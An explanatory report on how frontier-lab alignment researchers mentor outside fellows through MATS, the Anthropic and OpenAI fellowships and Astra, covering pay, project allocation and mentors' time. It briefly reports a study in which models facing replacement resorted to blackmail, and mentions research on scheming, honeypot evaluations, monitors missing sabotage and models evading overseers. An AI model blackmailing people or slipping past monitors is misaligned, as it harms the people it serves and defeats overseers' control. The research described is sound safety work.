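# How alignment researchers at frontier AI labs supervise outside fellows and scholars

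## The programmes, their terms and who takes part

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Alignment researchers at all three also supervise people their lab does not employ, whom most programmes now call fellows. A fellow works full time for several months on a research project supervised by one of these researchers, known as a mentor. The mentor usually supplies the idea or helps to shape it, meets the fellow about once a week and advises on what to try next, while keeping a regular job at the lab.

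The work on subliminal learning came out of an arrangement like this. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates number sequences, and a "student" model trained on them develops the same preference. In its list of past fellows' projects, Anthropic credits mentors including Samuel Marks, a member of its own staff, and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a separate organisation.

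Lab researchers supervise outside fellows through two main kinds of programme. In the first, an independent body recruits and pays the fellows and places them with mentors from many organisations. MATS, a nonprofit whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, works this way. In the second, a lab runs the programme in its own name and supplies mentors from its own staff, as with the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship.

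MATS, which long called its participants "scholars", divides its programme into streams. A stream is a mentor or group of mentors with their own research agenda, and applicants apply to streams much as they would to PhD supervisors. MATS also employs research managers. According to its *Frequently asked questions* page, they meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress and help when a project gets stuck. MATS says they also offer productivity coaching, career advice and help with conference submissions. A mentor at a lab can therefore leave some of a fellow's day-to-day support to a research manager. After the main programme, fellows may apply for an extension, which funds further months on the same line of research and requires the mentor's endorsement.

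### From informal collaboration to cohorts

Lab researchers worked with outsiders before their employers had programmes for it. When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it said it had worked on about a dozen projects with external collaborators in the preceding year, many of them published at leading venues. The company said it was starting the programme because supporting technical people in their first attempts at safety research through these collaborations had sped up progress on its own priorities.

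MATS is older, having run since late 2021. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest up to that point, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS, and that autumn it moved from two cohorts a year to three. MATS had supported more than 500 researchers by January 2026, and it reports 631 alumni in its call for the winter 2027 cohort. These totals include people who worked on AI policy or under mentors at small nonprofits. MATS does not give a separate figure for fellows supervised by lab staff, so the frontier labs have supervised at most 631 people through the programme, and probably far fewer.

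Anthropic's own programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, who were to start in March 2025 and stay for six months. By November 2026, Anthropic reported more than 200 participants since early 2025 and had cut the standard term to four months. That total may include fellows who worked on subjects other than alignment. A September 2026 notice, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), lists separate tracks for AI safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, and Anthropic does not break down the total by track.

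OpenAI was the last to announce a programme. On April 6, 2026, it invited applications for a pilot to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, with decisions due by July 25 (OpenAI, 2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes this as a six-month programme, though the dates span a little under five months. It is uncertain whether the cohort began on schedule. OpenAI does not appear to have announced the cohort's arrival or named any of the fellows. The clearest sign of activity is a list of mentors on the website of its partner, Constellation, which is evidence that OpenAI had found supervisors but only weak evidence that any fellows started in September.

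### Constellation, Astra and the case of Google DeepMind

Constellation is a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, and it runs a research centre in Berkeley, California. Both lab programmes rely on it. As Anthropic's official recruiting partner, Constellation manages applications and interviews, and fellows hear from a Constellation address. It also runs the Berkeley workspace and, according to a mid-2026 Anthropic posting, provides programme support to the safety and security fellows. OpenAI's fellows can use the same building, and OpenAI directs questions about applications to a Constellation mailbox. A fellow of either lab may therefore spend most working days at Constellation, among other visiting researchers, with the mentor visiting or calling in.

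Constellation also runs its own fellowship, Astra. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for the cohort of September 2026 to February 2027, offers much the same as MATS: a weekly meeting with a senior mentor, another with a research manager, and in-person work in Berkeley, with a smaller hub in London. Astra also has a stream for strategy and governance. The overview page, *Astra Fellowship*, lists eleven mentors for empirical research. Three of them work at frontier labs: Joe Benton at Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak at OpenAI. According to a footnote, all three take part through their own organisation's fellowship, which Constellation helps to run, so a fellow who wants to work under one of them would do so through that lab's programme. The other eight come from Redwood Research, Truthful AI and SecureBio.

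No Google DeepMind researcher appears on that list, and the company does not seem to run a safety fellowship like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though some alignment projects may well pass through Google's general schemes for students and visiting researchers. The visible route is MATS, which names Google DeepMind among its mentors' employers. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer), has supervised around 60 MATS fellows. He did so without a company fellowship, so the lack of one is a poor measure of how much Google DeepMind's staff supervise outside researchers.

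Labs with their own programmes also use MATS. Anthropic staff form the core of its largest shared stream, the "megastream", which also has mentors from Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. OpenAI's safety researchers have their own stream, and MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* page lists 18 mentors, though the list is tentative. Korbak is on the list, so the same person can take on fellows through both OpenAI's programme and MATS.

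### Pay, status and who can apply

The table gives the terms for the most recent cohort of each programme with published figures. All of these organisations publish their terms to recruit applicants, who soon find out whether a stipend or start date is accurate, so those details are fairly reliable. The head counts above are the organisations' own and are much harder for an outsider to check.

| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows, 2026 cohorts | OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Constellation's Astra, empirical stream, 2026–27 |
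|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, full time | 4 months, full time | Just under 5 months | About 5 months, full time |
| Stipend | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | $3,850 a week in the US (£2,310 in the UK, C$4,300 in Canada), plus benefits that vary by country | Monthly; OpenAI's announcement gives no amount | $8,400 a month |
| Compute budget | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, $8,000 on others | About $15,000 a month | API credits and compute support; no amount announced | Up to $15,000 a month |
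| Location | Berkeley or London; remote case by case | Berkeley or London; remote within the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or remote | Berkeley; London for UK-based fellows; remote rarely |
| Status | Recipient of a private grant from a nonprofit | Not an Anthropic employee | External researcher | Fellow on a stipend |
| Expected output | Research plan midway, presentation at the end | A public output, such as a paper submission | A paper, benchmark or dataset | A research project; no set format |
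| Access to internal systems | No general rule published | Mainly external infrastructure | None | No general rule published |

Anthropic's stipend held steady through mid-2026, when the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* notice still listed $3,850 a week. It may have changed since, because Anthropic refers applicants for its January 2027 cohort to the job description for the latest figure.

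The programmes now spend similar amounts per fellow on compute, the hired processing time on which fellows run their experiments. MATS has caught up quickly. It gave its summer 2026 fellows $12,000 for the whole twelve weeks and its autumn fellows $8,000 a month, and a winter 2027 fellow on a technical track can spend up to $16,000 a month. Stipends still differ widely, with an Anthropic fellow receiving about 2.4 times as much a week as a MATS fellow. Free housing in Berkeley narrows the difference but can hardly close it. MATS has also raised its stipend, from $15,000 for the summer 2026 programme to $19,200 for winter 2027, and it pays $7,680 a month during the extension. At the 2026 rates, Anthropic's stipend and compute together come to roughly $125,000 per fellow over four months, excluding the mentor's time.

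Fellows in all of these programmes have a different legal status from employees. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 announcement that fellows would "not be officially employed" by the company, and it does not guarantee them a job afterwards. MATS tells its fellows to treat the stipend as a private grant for independent research and an educational seminar, and they may owe tax on it in their home country.

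Because MATS counts as an educational programme, it can provide J-1 visas, the US visas for exchange visitors. About half of its fellows come from outside the United States. Astra also supports J-1 visas and certain kinds of student work permission. Anthropic sponsors visas for its full-time staff but not for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada and must live there during the programme. A strong applicant from India or Brazil without that right can therefore get an Anthropic mentor through MATS but not through Anthropic's own programme.

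None of the programmes asks for a doctorate or earlier safety research. Anthropic wants fluent Python and looks for the ability to carry research through, and it mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI also welcomes people from social science and human-computer interaction, and it requires references. MATS is open to anyone over 18. The intended audience has shifted a little over time. Anthropic designed its pilot mainly for mid-career technical professionals, while the USC notice of September 2026 recommends the programme to students about to graduate, though that emphasis may be the university's own.

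Anthropic's job description for the 2026 cohorts lists fifteen possible supervisors. Some are junior enough to run experiments every day, while others, such as Jan Leike, are among the best-known people in the field. OpenAI's mentors in MATS include research scientists, software engineers, a security specialist and a technical programme manager.

### What fellows can and cannot use

Fellows at Anthropic work mainly on external infrastructure, which means open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and public interfaces to released models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a reason in its programme documents, but several are plausible. A lab's unreleased models and training methods are commercial secrets, sharing them is a security risk, and a fellow may be working for a competitor six months later. The labs also want fellows to produce public work, and results from public models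 need less clearance and can be repeated by other researchers.

Much alignment research fits within these limits. In one Anthropic project, fellows placed 16 frontier models from several developers in simulated companies, let them send emails and read sensitive files, and recorded what they did when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Models from across the labs resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. This kind of experiment only requires sending text to a model and reading its reply. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, needed more access because they were building tools to trace the internal steps a model takes to produce an output. The wider research community could use such tools on open-weight models.

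OpenAI's rule is stricter in its wording. Its fellows receive API credits, which pay for use of the interface open to outside developers, "and other resources as appropriate", but no access to internal systems. In practice a fellow can test how a released model behaves, compare it with a rival company's model or build a benchmark around it. Questions about how the model came to behave that way are harder to answer, because fellows can't see the training data, the code or the versions from partway through training. The mentor can see these, and can steer a fellow toward a question that matters inside the company or later try the fellow's method on an internal model, but isn't free to explain everything that prompted the advice.

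In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give another group of outsiders much more access than a safety fellow starts with. It will let six specialists from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, work inside the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that they are to receive relevant code and datasets, results of training runs and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI kept the right to withhold material on security or intellectual property grounds, which lends some support to the reasons suggested above for keeping fellows outside. Some researchers thought even this access was too limited. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors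 could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessing organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

Fellows' work is less separate from the labs' internal work than the rules suggest. Anthropic writes that fellows will "primarily" use external infrastructure, which leaves room for exceptions, and a lab can use fellows' results internally even when the fellows have no internal access. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards for models it released at its ASL-3 level of protection. The sample projects for OpenAI's stream at MATS include turning production data (records of real use) into tests for monitoring a model's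 reasoning. MATS does not specify whether the fellow or only the mentor would handle that data.

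## Programme documents on how projects are handed out

A fellow's choice of project starts to narrow at the application. People who apply to MATS fill in a general form and pick tracks, broad groupings such as empirical research, theory or biosecurity. They then apply to particular streams within those tracks, as MATS explains, so the general subject is fixed before a fellow arrives. How the fellow then gets a project depends largely on how many mentors share the stream. If one mentor runs it, the fellow already knows who will supervise and agrees on a topic with them. If a lab's staff pool their places, the fellow picks a project first and gets the mentor attached to it.

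MATS (2026) says in its general information for applicants that most fellows work on an independent project, which they typically scope with their mentor in the early weeks. Fellows in the large lab streams have less to decide, because their mentors arrive with proposals.

### Pitch sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic's stream at MATS begins with a session in which mentors pitch projects. According to MATS's *Anthropic* page, fellows then have about a week to try out the ideas that interest them before submitting their preferences. The stream assigns projects from the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other interested supervisors may join as co-mentors.

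MATS describes the trial week as a chance to "derisk" projects, or find out early whether they are likely to fail. Suppose a mentor proposes to study how often one model, acting as a monitor, misses sabotage by another. A fellow could build a crude version in two days and run it on fifty examples. If the monitor misses some, the fellow has failures to study, but if it catches all fifty, the project needs a harder setting or a different question. The fellow also finds out what the work is like from day to day, which is hard to judge from a pitch. However, the trial takes up one week of a twelve-week programme, and a fellow who switches projects may not be able to reuse much of the work.

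In the megastream, the pitch session includes mentors from outside Anthropic. According to MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* page, dozens of researchers pitch projects to the same group of fellows. Applicants can name mentors who interest them, but a single application goes to every mentor in the stream. Because the researcher who pitches a project becomes the primary mentor, a fellow who applied hoping to work with Anthropic could spend the programme under someone from Redwood Research.

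Fellows may also propose projects. The assignment rule doesn't quite cover this case, since a fellow can't be their own primary mentor. Presumably the project goes ahead only if a mentor wants to adopt it. MATS says the matching takes account of fellows' research interests and what they want from the programme, but it doesn't explain what happens when several fellows want the same project. Some of them could share it, because fellows in this stream often work together.

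Anthropic's own fellowship works in a similar way, though Anthropic publishes fewer details. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows, it says, "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors". In the job description for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic gives mentors more control, saying they "will lead projects" in selected research areas. Both descriptions can be true of the same project if the fellow has a real choice at the start and the mentor makes the final decisions later. Anthropic doesn't mention a trial week or a ranking form in either description.

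OpenAI has published even less about how it assigns projects. Its fellowship announcement listed priority areas, including robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods and the oversight of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). OpenAI said fellows would work closely with its mentors, but did not say how it would match people to projects.

### Ranked allocation at Google DeepMind

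In Google DeepMind's London stream, mentors circulate a list of project proposals shortly before the programme starts. Each proposal has a primary mentor and sometimes a secondary one. Fellows look up the relevant literature, question the mentors and talk to each other, then fill in a form ranking their top few projects and naming any teammates or mentors they would prefer. According to MATS's *Google DeepMind* page, the mentors use these forms to assign fellows to teams and projects, satisfying everyone's preferences as far as possible.

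The stream studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. The page lists 22 fairly specific sample directions, and the mentors have advised on many of them before. Several involve "honeypot" evaluations, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave and record whether it does. Another would examine how far a model could get around its overseers by acting slightly suspiciously all the time.

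In a hypothetical allocation of this kind, four fellows rank three projects, one on monitoring, one on evaluations and one on training. They work in teams of two or three, as in the Google DeepMind stream.

| Fellow | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monitoring | Evaluations | Training | Monitoring (first choice) |
| Ben | Monitoring | Evaluations | Training | Evaluations (second choice) |
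| Chloe | Monitoring | Training | Evaluations | Monitoring (first choice) |
| Dev | Evaluations | Training | Monitoring | Evaluations (first choice) |

Three of the four want monitoring, but if all three got it, Dev would be alone on evaluations, so somebody has to move. One way to decide is to score each placement by its rank, with 1 for a first choice and 3 for a third, and look for the lowest total. Moving either Ana or Ben to evaluations gives a total of 5. Moving Chloe there gives 6 because she ranked it last, and keeping Ana and Ben on monitoring while putting Chloe and Dev on training also gives 6. Teammate preferences can break the tie between Ana and Ben. Ben named Dev as somebody he would like to work with, so Ben moves. He gets his second choice even though he and Ana submitted the same ranking, and the mentor who proposed the training project gets no team.

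Chloe keeps her place partly because she ranked evaluations last. If Ben had done the same, Ana would have had to move instead. A fellow can therefore gain under this scoring by exaggerating their dislike of the project they are most likely to get. MATS does not publish a formula, and adding up ranks is only one way to satisfy preferences "maximally". The mentors could instead ensure nobody gets a third choice, or settle difficult cases by talking to people, which would be easy enough in a small group.

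In a stream description on the MATS website, one Google DeepMind mentor tells applicants not to expect to work on their own research idea. The mentor expected to put together a joint list of proposals with colleagues. Fellows would start from one of the mentors' ideas and have the option to "iterate" on it.

### Neel Nanda's selection funnel

Nanda's stream puts most of its effort into selecting people. Under the procedure he set out in 2025, applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they choose, then send him a write-up of what they learned. They can spend up to two more hours on a summary. About 32 applicants enter a paid, five-week exploration phase, held online. For the first three weeks they prepare part time by reading, attending talks and doing projects of a few days each. For the last two they work full time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda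 then selects about eight people for the twelve-week research phase, based largely on the sprint, and they work in pairs on a paper.

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave the same head counts for the following summer. Applications closed on December 23. The exploration phase was to run from February 2 to March 6, and the main research phase from June 1 to August 21. Nanda's stream opens earlier than the others to make room for the extra exploration phase.

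The application tests whether somebody can find a good problem, a skill that matters less in streams where mentors supply a list. Nanda suggests problems and admits he is more excited by work close to his own interests, but he considers choosing a problem part of research skill and judges it along with the experiments and the writing. Before he commits to supervising somebody for twelve weeks, he has seen how they handle a problem alone and how they work with a partner. Mentors in other MATS streams rely on some combination of references, coding tests, shorter work tests and interviews.

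Each applicant does at least a day and a half of work, and about three in four of those who reach the exploration phase go no further in Nanda's stream. He warns applicants that the competition can be stressful. By his count, five people from the summer 2025 cohort who took part only in the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. The sprint can therefore lead to research that Nanda supervises, at least lightly, outside the eight places in his stream.

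Nanda describes in much less detail how a pair settles on the topic of its main paper. The pair might continue the work from its sprint, take up one of his suggestions or start something new.

### Talking projects through

Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works with him at Google DeepMind, has the simplest procedure. On MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, the project selection entry is a single line stating that the mentor will talk through project ideas with the fellow. Conmy says he is interested in directions that fellows are excited about, and suggests three areas: the interpretability of models that reason step by step before answering, getting strange behaviour out of models that nobody has trained to misbehave, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

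A mentor can adapt a project to a particular fellow more easily in conversation than through a form. If a fellow has a background in statistics and a half-formed idea about reasoning models, the two of them can work out a version that suits both. Talking also gives the mentor much influence, since a newcomer may find it hard to turn down a suggestion from someone far more experienced. Conmy is open about wanting that influence. He enjoys being closely involved in projects and finds it easier to steer one than to teach someone from scratch to run experiments quickly, so speed is one of the main things he looks for in applicants.

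He also arranges collaborations between new fellows in the same intake, or between a new fellow and one of his fellows in the extension. He interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda does not take on, so a sprint project can serve as an application to both mentors.

MATS streams outside the frontier labs vary more in how much choice they give fellows. According to MATS, Asymmetric Security, which responds to real cyber incidents and holds non-public data, sets the project's direction but leaves fellows what it calls "significant tactical freedom". This makes sense when a project depends on the mentor's data. The stream on MATS's *Team Shard* page is more open. It offers several directions but also accepts any "conceptually motivated" empirical research that would make advanced AI safer. Among the lab mentors, Conmy comes closest to that openness and the Google DeepMind group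 stream is furthest from it.

### What makes a project suitable

Projects have to meet much the same conditions however they are assigned. In the job description for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic asks for an empirical project that fits its research priorities and that fellows can turn into a public output within four months, largely without internal access. A good idea can be unsuitable if it misses just one of these conditions. For example, a study of when during training Claude acquired a certain habit would need too much internal access, and a new theory of machine ethics would be a poor fit because the programme wants experiments.

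Projects mostly meet the first condition, fit with the lab's priorities, before fellows see them, because mentors pitch ideas from their own field. Anthropic's list of areas includes scalable oversight (supervising models more capable than their supervisors) and adversarial robustness (keeping models safe under deliberate attack). The fit also helps fellows, because a mentor who needs the answer has a reason to stay involved, and at least one person inside the lab will be interested in the result. Some critics complain that labs steer outside research in this way.

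One project from Anthropic's fellowship combines these conditions. Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, worked on AI agents that look for flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Anthropic reports that the agents identified vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million and discovered two previously unknown ones. The company has said that it is concerned about the misuse of models for cyberattacks. Blockchain code is often open to inspection, so such a study needs little from inside a lab. The outcome is also easy to measure, because an attack either works or fails and the contract holds a known sum. This makes it easier to reach a result in a few months.

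Time is the tightest limit on MATS projects. After the trial week and the assignment, a fellow in Anthropic's stream has about eleven of the twelve weeks left, and would have had nine in the ten-week programme of autumn 2026. MATS wants empirical projects to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper, a set of evaluations, a software tool or a technical report. A project that needs two months of data collection before its first result is therefore risky. Anthropic's stream looks for people who can "run a lot of experiments quickly", which only helps if the question can be split into many short experiments, so that a fellow can learn from a failed one and try something else the next day.

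According to MATS, about 75 per cent of its fellows continue for a further six to twelve months, so a mentor can reasonably pitch a project too large for twelve weeks if the first part gives a result worth showing. Anthropic has shortened its fellowship since the pilot but made its stated goal a little more flexible. It aimed for every fellow in the pilot to produce a paper as first or joint first author. It now asks for a public output "like a paper", which could also be a dataset or a tool.

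These conditions may favour modest questions over important ones, since a small experiment on a public model is easier to finish and publish than an attempt at a hard problem. The programmes seem aware of the risk. MATS wants empirical fellows to be able to explain how their work reduces danger from frontier models, and says that a successful publication is not enough. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page, Nanda first identifies what stands between the present state of research and where it needs to be when AI reaches human-level generality, then picks the problems that researchers can make progress on with today's models. He therefore considers importance before feasibility, though his approach still excludes some important problems.

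### Who decides what

Mentors have the most control over the research question. At Google DeepMind they write the proposals, and in Anthropic's stream they present most of the pitches. A fellow can choose among these, reshape one or, in Anthropic's stream, offer an alternative. Nanda's applicants can choose any problem for their application, though they know who will judge it. In its call for summer 2025, MATS (2025) listed "influence on project choices" first among the ways mentors vary.

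Nanda's view of supervision helps explain why the research question usually comes from the mentor. He separates the daily work of coding and running experiments from what researchers call taste, the judgement to choose a good problem, design a clean test or recognise a dead end. Taste takes years to acquire, because feedback on such choices is slow and unreliable, but very little time to use. A mentor with a full-time job can therefore contribute a lot in a short conversation and leave the time-consuming work to the fellow. If he is right, a newcomer who insists on their own question gives up much of what the mentor can offer. But a fellow who never chooses a question gets little practice at it, and Nanda says he wants to develop his fellows' taste as well as guide them with his own.

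Decisions about method are shared more evenly. Google DeepMind's mentors give guidance at a weekly meeting and look for fellows who can design sound experiments and come up with further questions that fit the project plan. David Lindner, one of the company's researchers, uses his project meetings to discuss overall direction, according to MATS's *David Lindner* page. Between meetings, fellows decide which experiment to run first, how to write the code and what to do when a result looks odd. Some teams in Anthropic's stream also hold short daily meetings without a mentor. Teammates limit a fellow's freedom too, since the Google DeepMind stream asks fellows to commit to the team's direction once the team has settled on it, even if they argued for something else.

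The mentor has more say at the larger turning points. MATS describes the primary mentor in Anthropic's stream as the "main decision-maker on key milestones" and the person fellows go to first for advice. Co-mentors attend meetings as needed and comment on the work, and some become as involved as the primary mentor. Having two or three senior people on a project gives a fellow more advice, some of it likely to conflict, but the primary mentor's role at least makes clear whose view prevails.

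The documents cover stopping a project in much less detail. Anthropic's trial week lets fellows drop a weak idea before anybody has committed to it, and MATS says that those who do well are willing to revise or abandon their first ideas. Once a project is under way, Nanda, as a supervisor, offers advice on when to leave a dead end, which suggests that the decision in his stream usually follows his advice. None of this establishes what happens when a fellow and mentor disagree about whether to stop.

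Mentors have the most influence over a project at the end of the main programme, when a fellow needs their endorsement for an extension. The fellow also has to pass a double-blind review. For the summer 2025 cohort, reviewers assessed the research plan that fellows write partway through the programme, which covers the risk they want to address, how their work would reduce it and what they intend to do. The review gives people other than the mentor a say in which projects continue. Fellows also have a reason to agree on the plan with their mentor early, because it both guides their work and forms part of their case for more funding. MATS expects fellows in the extension to work with high autonomy, so they may gain more control over their research once they have shown that they can carry out someone else's idea.

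All of these documents describe intentions, mostly for applicants. They do not record how many Google DeepMind fellows got their first choice, how often a mentor in Anthropic's stream adopted a fellow's pitch, or how many projects changed direction after the second week. Mentors may depart from these intentions, for example by persuading every fellow to take the same favourite project after offering a free choice, or by accepting a fellow's good idea after warning applicants not to bring their own.

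## Schedules and mentors' statements on how much time supervision takes

Lab mentors who give a figure usually meet a fellow, or a small group of fellows, for about an hour a week. They also spend time on messages, unscheduled calls and papers, but rarely say how much. For a mentor with four fellows, the meetings alone take about a tenth of a working week, and the full commitment could plausibly reach a third. Fellows do nearly all of their work without the mentor present.

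### A supervised week

In 2024, Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic, described in unusual detail the norms he followed on most of the projects he supervised outside the company, mainly for people new to research. His habits may have changed since, but he still mentors in Anthropic's stream, where fellows meet their mentors and collaborators every week, according to MATS.

Perez asked fellows to present their results as slides, with the plots and tables they wanted to discuss, and to bring a ranked list of next steps. He thought supervisors, who know a project less well than the fellow does, could judge a list more easily than come up with one. Fellows also had to plan how long to spend on each item, because discussion of the first one tends to run long. Ideally a fellow would have run more experiments than they could go through even in an hour. If a fellow had tried ten ways of prompting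 a model and two changed the result, the meeting would cover those two and what to try next.

Each project had its own channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. After every full day of work, fellows posted what they had done, what they planned to do and what was holding them up. Perez read these updates when he could, so he could notice wasted effort before the next meeting, but he warned that a reply might take one to seven days. Other mentors promise quicker replies. On his MATS page, David Lindner of Google DeepMind offers quick feedback on Slack and help with anything that blocks a fellow's progress. The mentors of another stream, on the science of scheming, typically reply within a day.

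Perez shared a link to his calendar and wanted each fellow to book an individual call every four weeks, even with nothing particular to discuss, to catch problems that nobody would raise in a group. He thought most people booked too few calls. One of his fellows in the Astra programme agreed that Perez's collaborators "routinely underbook meetings". According to MATS, Conmy fairly often sets up extra meetings himself to see how fellows are doing and to deal with matters outside the project.

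Mentors mostly look at results when they review work. In an interview recorded in July 2025 with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he often didn't read his fellows' code and just hoped it wasn't full of bugs. This saves him a lot of time, but fellows have to catch their own mistakes, and a bug that produces a believable result could end up in a paper. He does expect fellows to be suspicious of their findings and look for experiments that might disprove them.

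Drafts take more of the mentor's attention towards the end. Perez estimated that writing a paper took two to four weeks or more, and longer for a first paper, partly because the writing exposes gaps that need new experiments. Nanda tries to get his fellows to work hard on the title, abstract and main figure, since many readers will see nothing else. A mentor can comment on those in a few minutes, but checking whether the experiments support every claim takes much longer.

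Teammates and MATS staff provide much of the support that mentors don't. Lindner's fellows write code and discuss experiments with each other day to day, and he divides the twelve weeks into short sprints with deadlines, which keep a team moving without his constant attention. Perez advised full-time fellows to hold at least one meeting a week without him. One research manager in MATS's London office says the mentor and fellow talk only about the research, and the research manager handles everything else. That can include holding fellows to their goals, settling disputes between teammates, helping fellows sleep better, and helping them get the most from their time with the mentor. MATS reported that research managers also supported fellows during the spring 2024 extension.

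In practice the division is less clear. Conmy's extra meetings cover some of the same topics, and Nanda says some fellows value him as a light-touch manager who reassures them and holds them accountable. Still, an employee would normally take many of these problems to a line manager, and MATS spares its mentors most of that work.

### What mentors say they give

The table lists the figures that mentors and programmes have stated. These mentors include Turner and Cloud, who run the Team Shard stream at MATS and describe its routine on their website.

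| Mentor or programme | Present employer | Scheduled time | Other contact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conmy | Anthropic; at Google DeepMind when he gave these hours | 1 hour a week, in a group | Frequent extra meetings, help with obstacles | MATS |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | 1.5 hours a week with each pair | Some Slack support | 80,000 Hours |
| David Lindner | Google DeepMind | One meeting a week per project, length not given | Slack | MATS |
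| Alex Turner | Not given | About 45 minutes a week with each fellow | Weekly team lunch, occasional meetings with Alex Cloud | Turner and Cloud |
| Ethan Perez, in 2024 | Anthropic | About an hour a week | Slack, calls that fellows book | Perez's advice to collaborators |
| Anthropic's stream | Anthropic | One meeting a week, length not given | Co-mentors join as needed | MATS |
| MATS minimum, early 2025 | Any | At least 1 hour a week | More frequent contact on Slack | MATS |
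| MATS default, by one staff account | Any | 30 minutes a week | None mentioned | A research manager in London |

Conmy has moved to Anthropic since he gave his hours, according to his newer MATS page, which has no figure for meetings. He may well have kept the same routine, but this is unconfirmed. Turner may not be a lab mentor, since the Team Shard website doesn't name his employer, though his co-mentor Cloud went from the programme to a job at Anthropic. No OpenAI mentor appears to have stated a figure.

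An hour with a group takes much less of the mentor's time per fellow than an hour with one person. If Conmy meets four fellows together for an hour, each of them gets an hour of discussion, but he spends only 15 minutes per fellow. Nanda's 90 minutes with a pair comes to 45 minutes per fellow, the same as Turner's individual meetings, although Nanda's fellows meet with him for twice as long. In a group meeting, fellows also hear advice on other people's work, which may or may not help them, and they have less chance to raise something private.

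MATS's one-hour minimum seems to conflict with the research manager's default of 30 minutes. MATS may have relaxed the rule after early 2025, or the hour may have included group meetings while the research manager meant only individual ones. Turner and Cloud also describe half an hour with a remote mentor as typical of other streams. They were trying to attract applicants, so they had a reason to pick an unflattering comparison, but two separate accounts make it likely that a fair number of fellows get only half an hour. Some fellows get much more, such as those in one monitoring stream, which has two 60-minute calls a week with everyone on the same project. Its mentor hopes that after a few weeks fellows will understand the work better than he or she does.

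All of these figures describe the time mentors plan or offer to spend. Mentors may cancel meetings when they are travelling or working on a model release, and may spend far longer than planned on a project that absorbs them.

### A mentor's time budget

Suppose a lab researcher supervises four fellows for twelve weeks, and everyone works 40 hours a week. Each week, the researcher meets each fellow alone for 45 minutes and the whole group for an hour.

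The individual meetings take 3 hours a week (4 × 45 minutes), and the shared hour brings the total to 4 hours, a tenth of the mentor's working time. Over twelve weeks, the mentor spends 4 × 12 = 48 hours in meetings, and the four fellows work 4 × 40 × 12 = 1,920 hours. That is 40 hours of fellows' work, or 10 hours per fellow, for every hour the mentor spends in meetings.

Four fellows is a large group for MATS, whose summer 2026 cohort averaged 1.2 fellows per mentor, though many of those mentors share projects. Nanda has eight fellows, who work in four pairs. He meets each pair for 90 minutes a week, so he spends 6 hours a week in all, or 72 hours over twelve weeks. His fellows work 3,840 hours in that time, about 53 hours for each hour he spends in meetings.

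Because of these ratios, a few hours of advice can be worth a busy researcher's time. If the mentor in the example steers a single fellow away from a two-week dead end, that saves 80 hours of work, which is more time than all the meetings take. But a mentor who suggests a poor direction on Monday may not find out until the following Monday, after a pair of fellows has spent 80 hours on it.

### Time outside the meetings

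The 48 hours exclude much of the work, including choosing fellows. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by a fellow who joined OpenAI's stream in autumn 2026, describes a 25-minute interview. The applicant gave a short presentation on a paper received the day before, then discussed research interests. The interviewer brought up the applicant's essay, so somebody on the mentors' side had presumably read it. The applicant wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, or about 500 per stream. One application of that length is quick to read, but reading dozens takes much longer.

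MATS has done some of that reading since summer 2026, when it began reviewing applications centrally, according to *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an analysis of how MATS streams choose fellows. Mentors still decide whom to interview and accept.

Mentors also have to prepare projects to pitch, answer messages, join other mentors' projects, comment on drafts and write references. Nobody seems to have recorded how long these tasks take, so the table below uses assumed figures for the mentor in the example, whose four fellows write two papers. The low column is for an efficient mentor who leaves a lot to fellows and research managers, and the high column is for one who gets closely involved.

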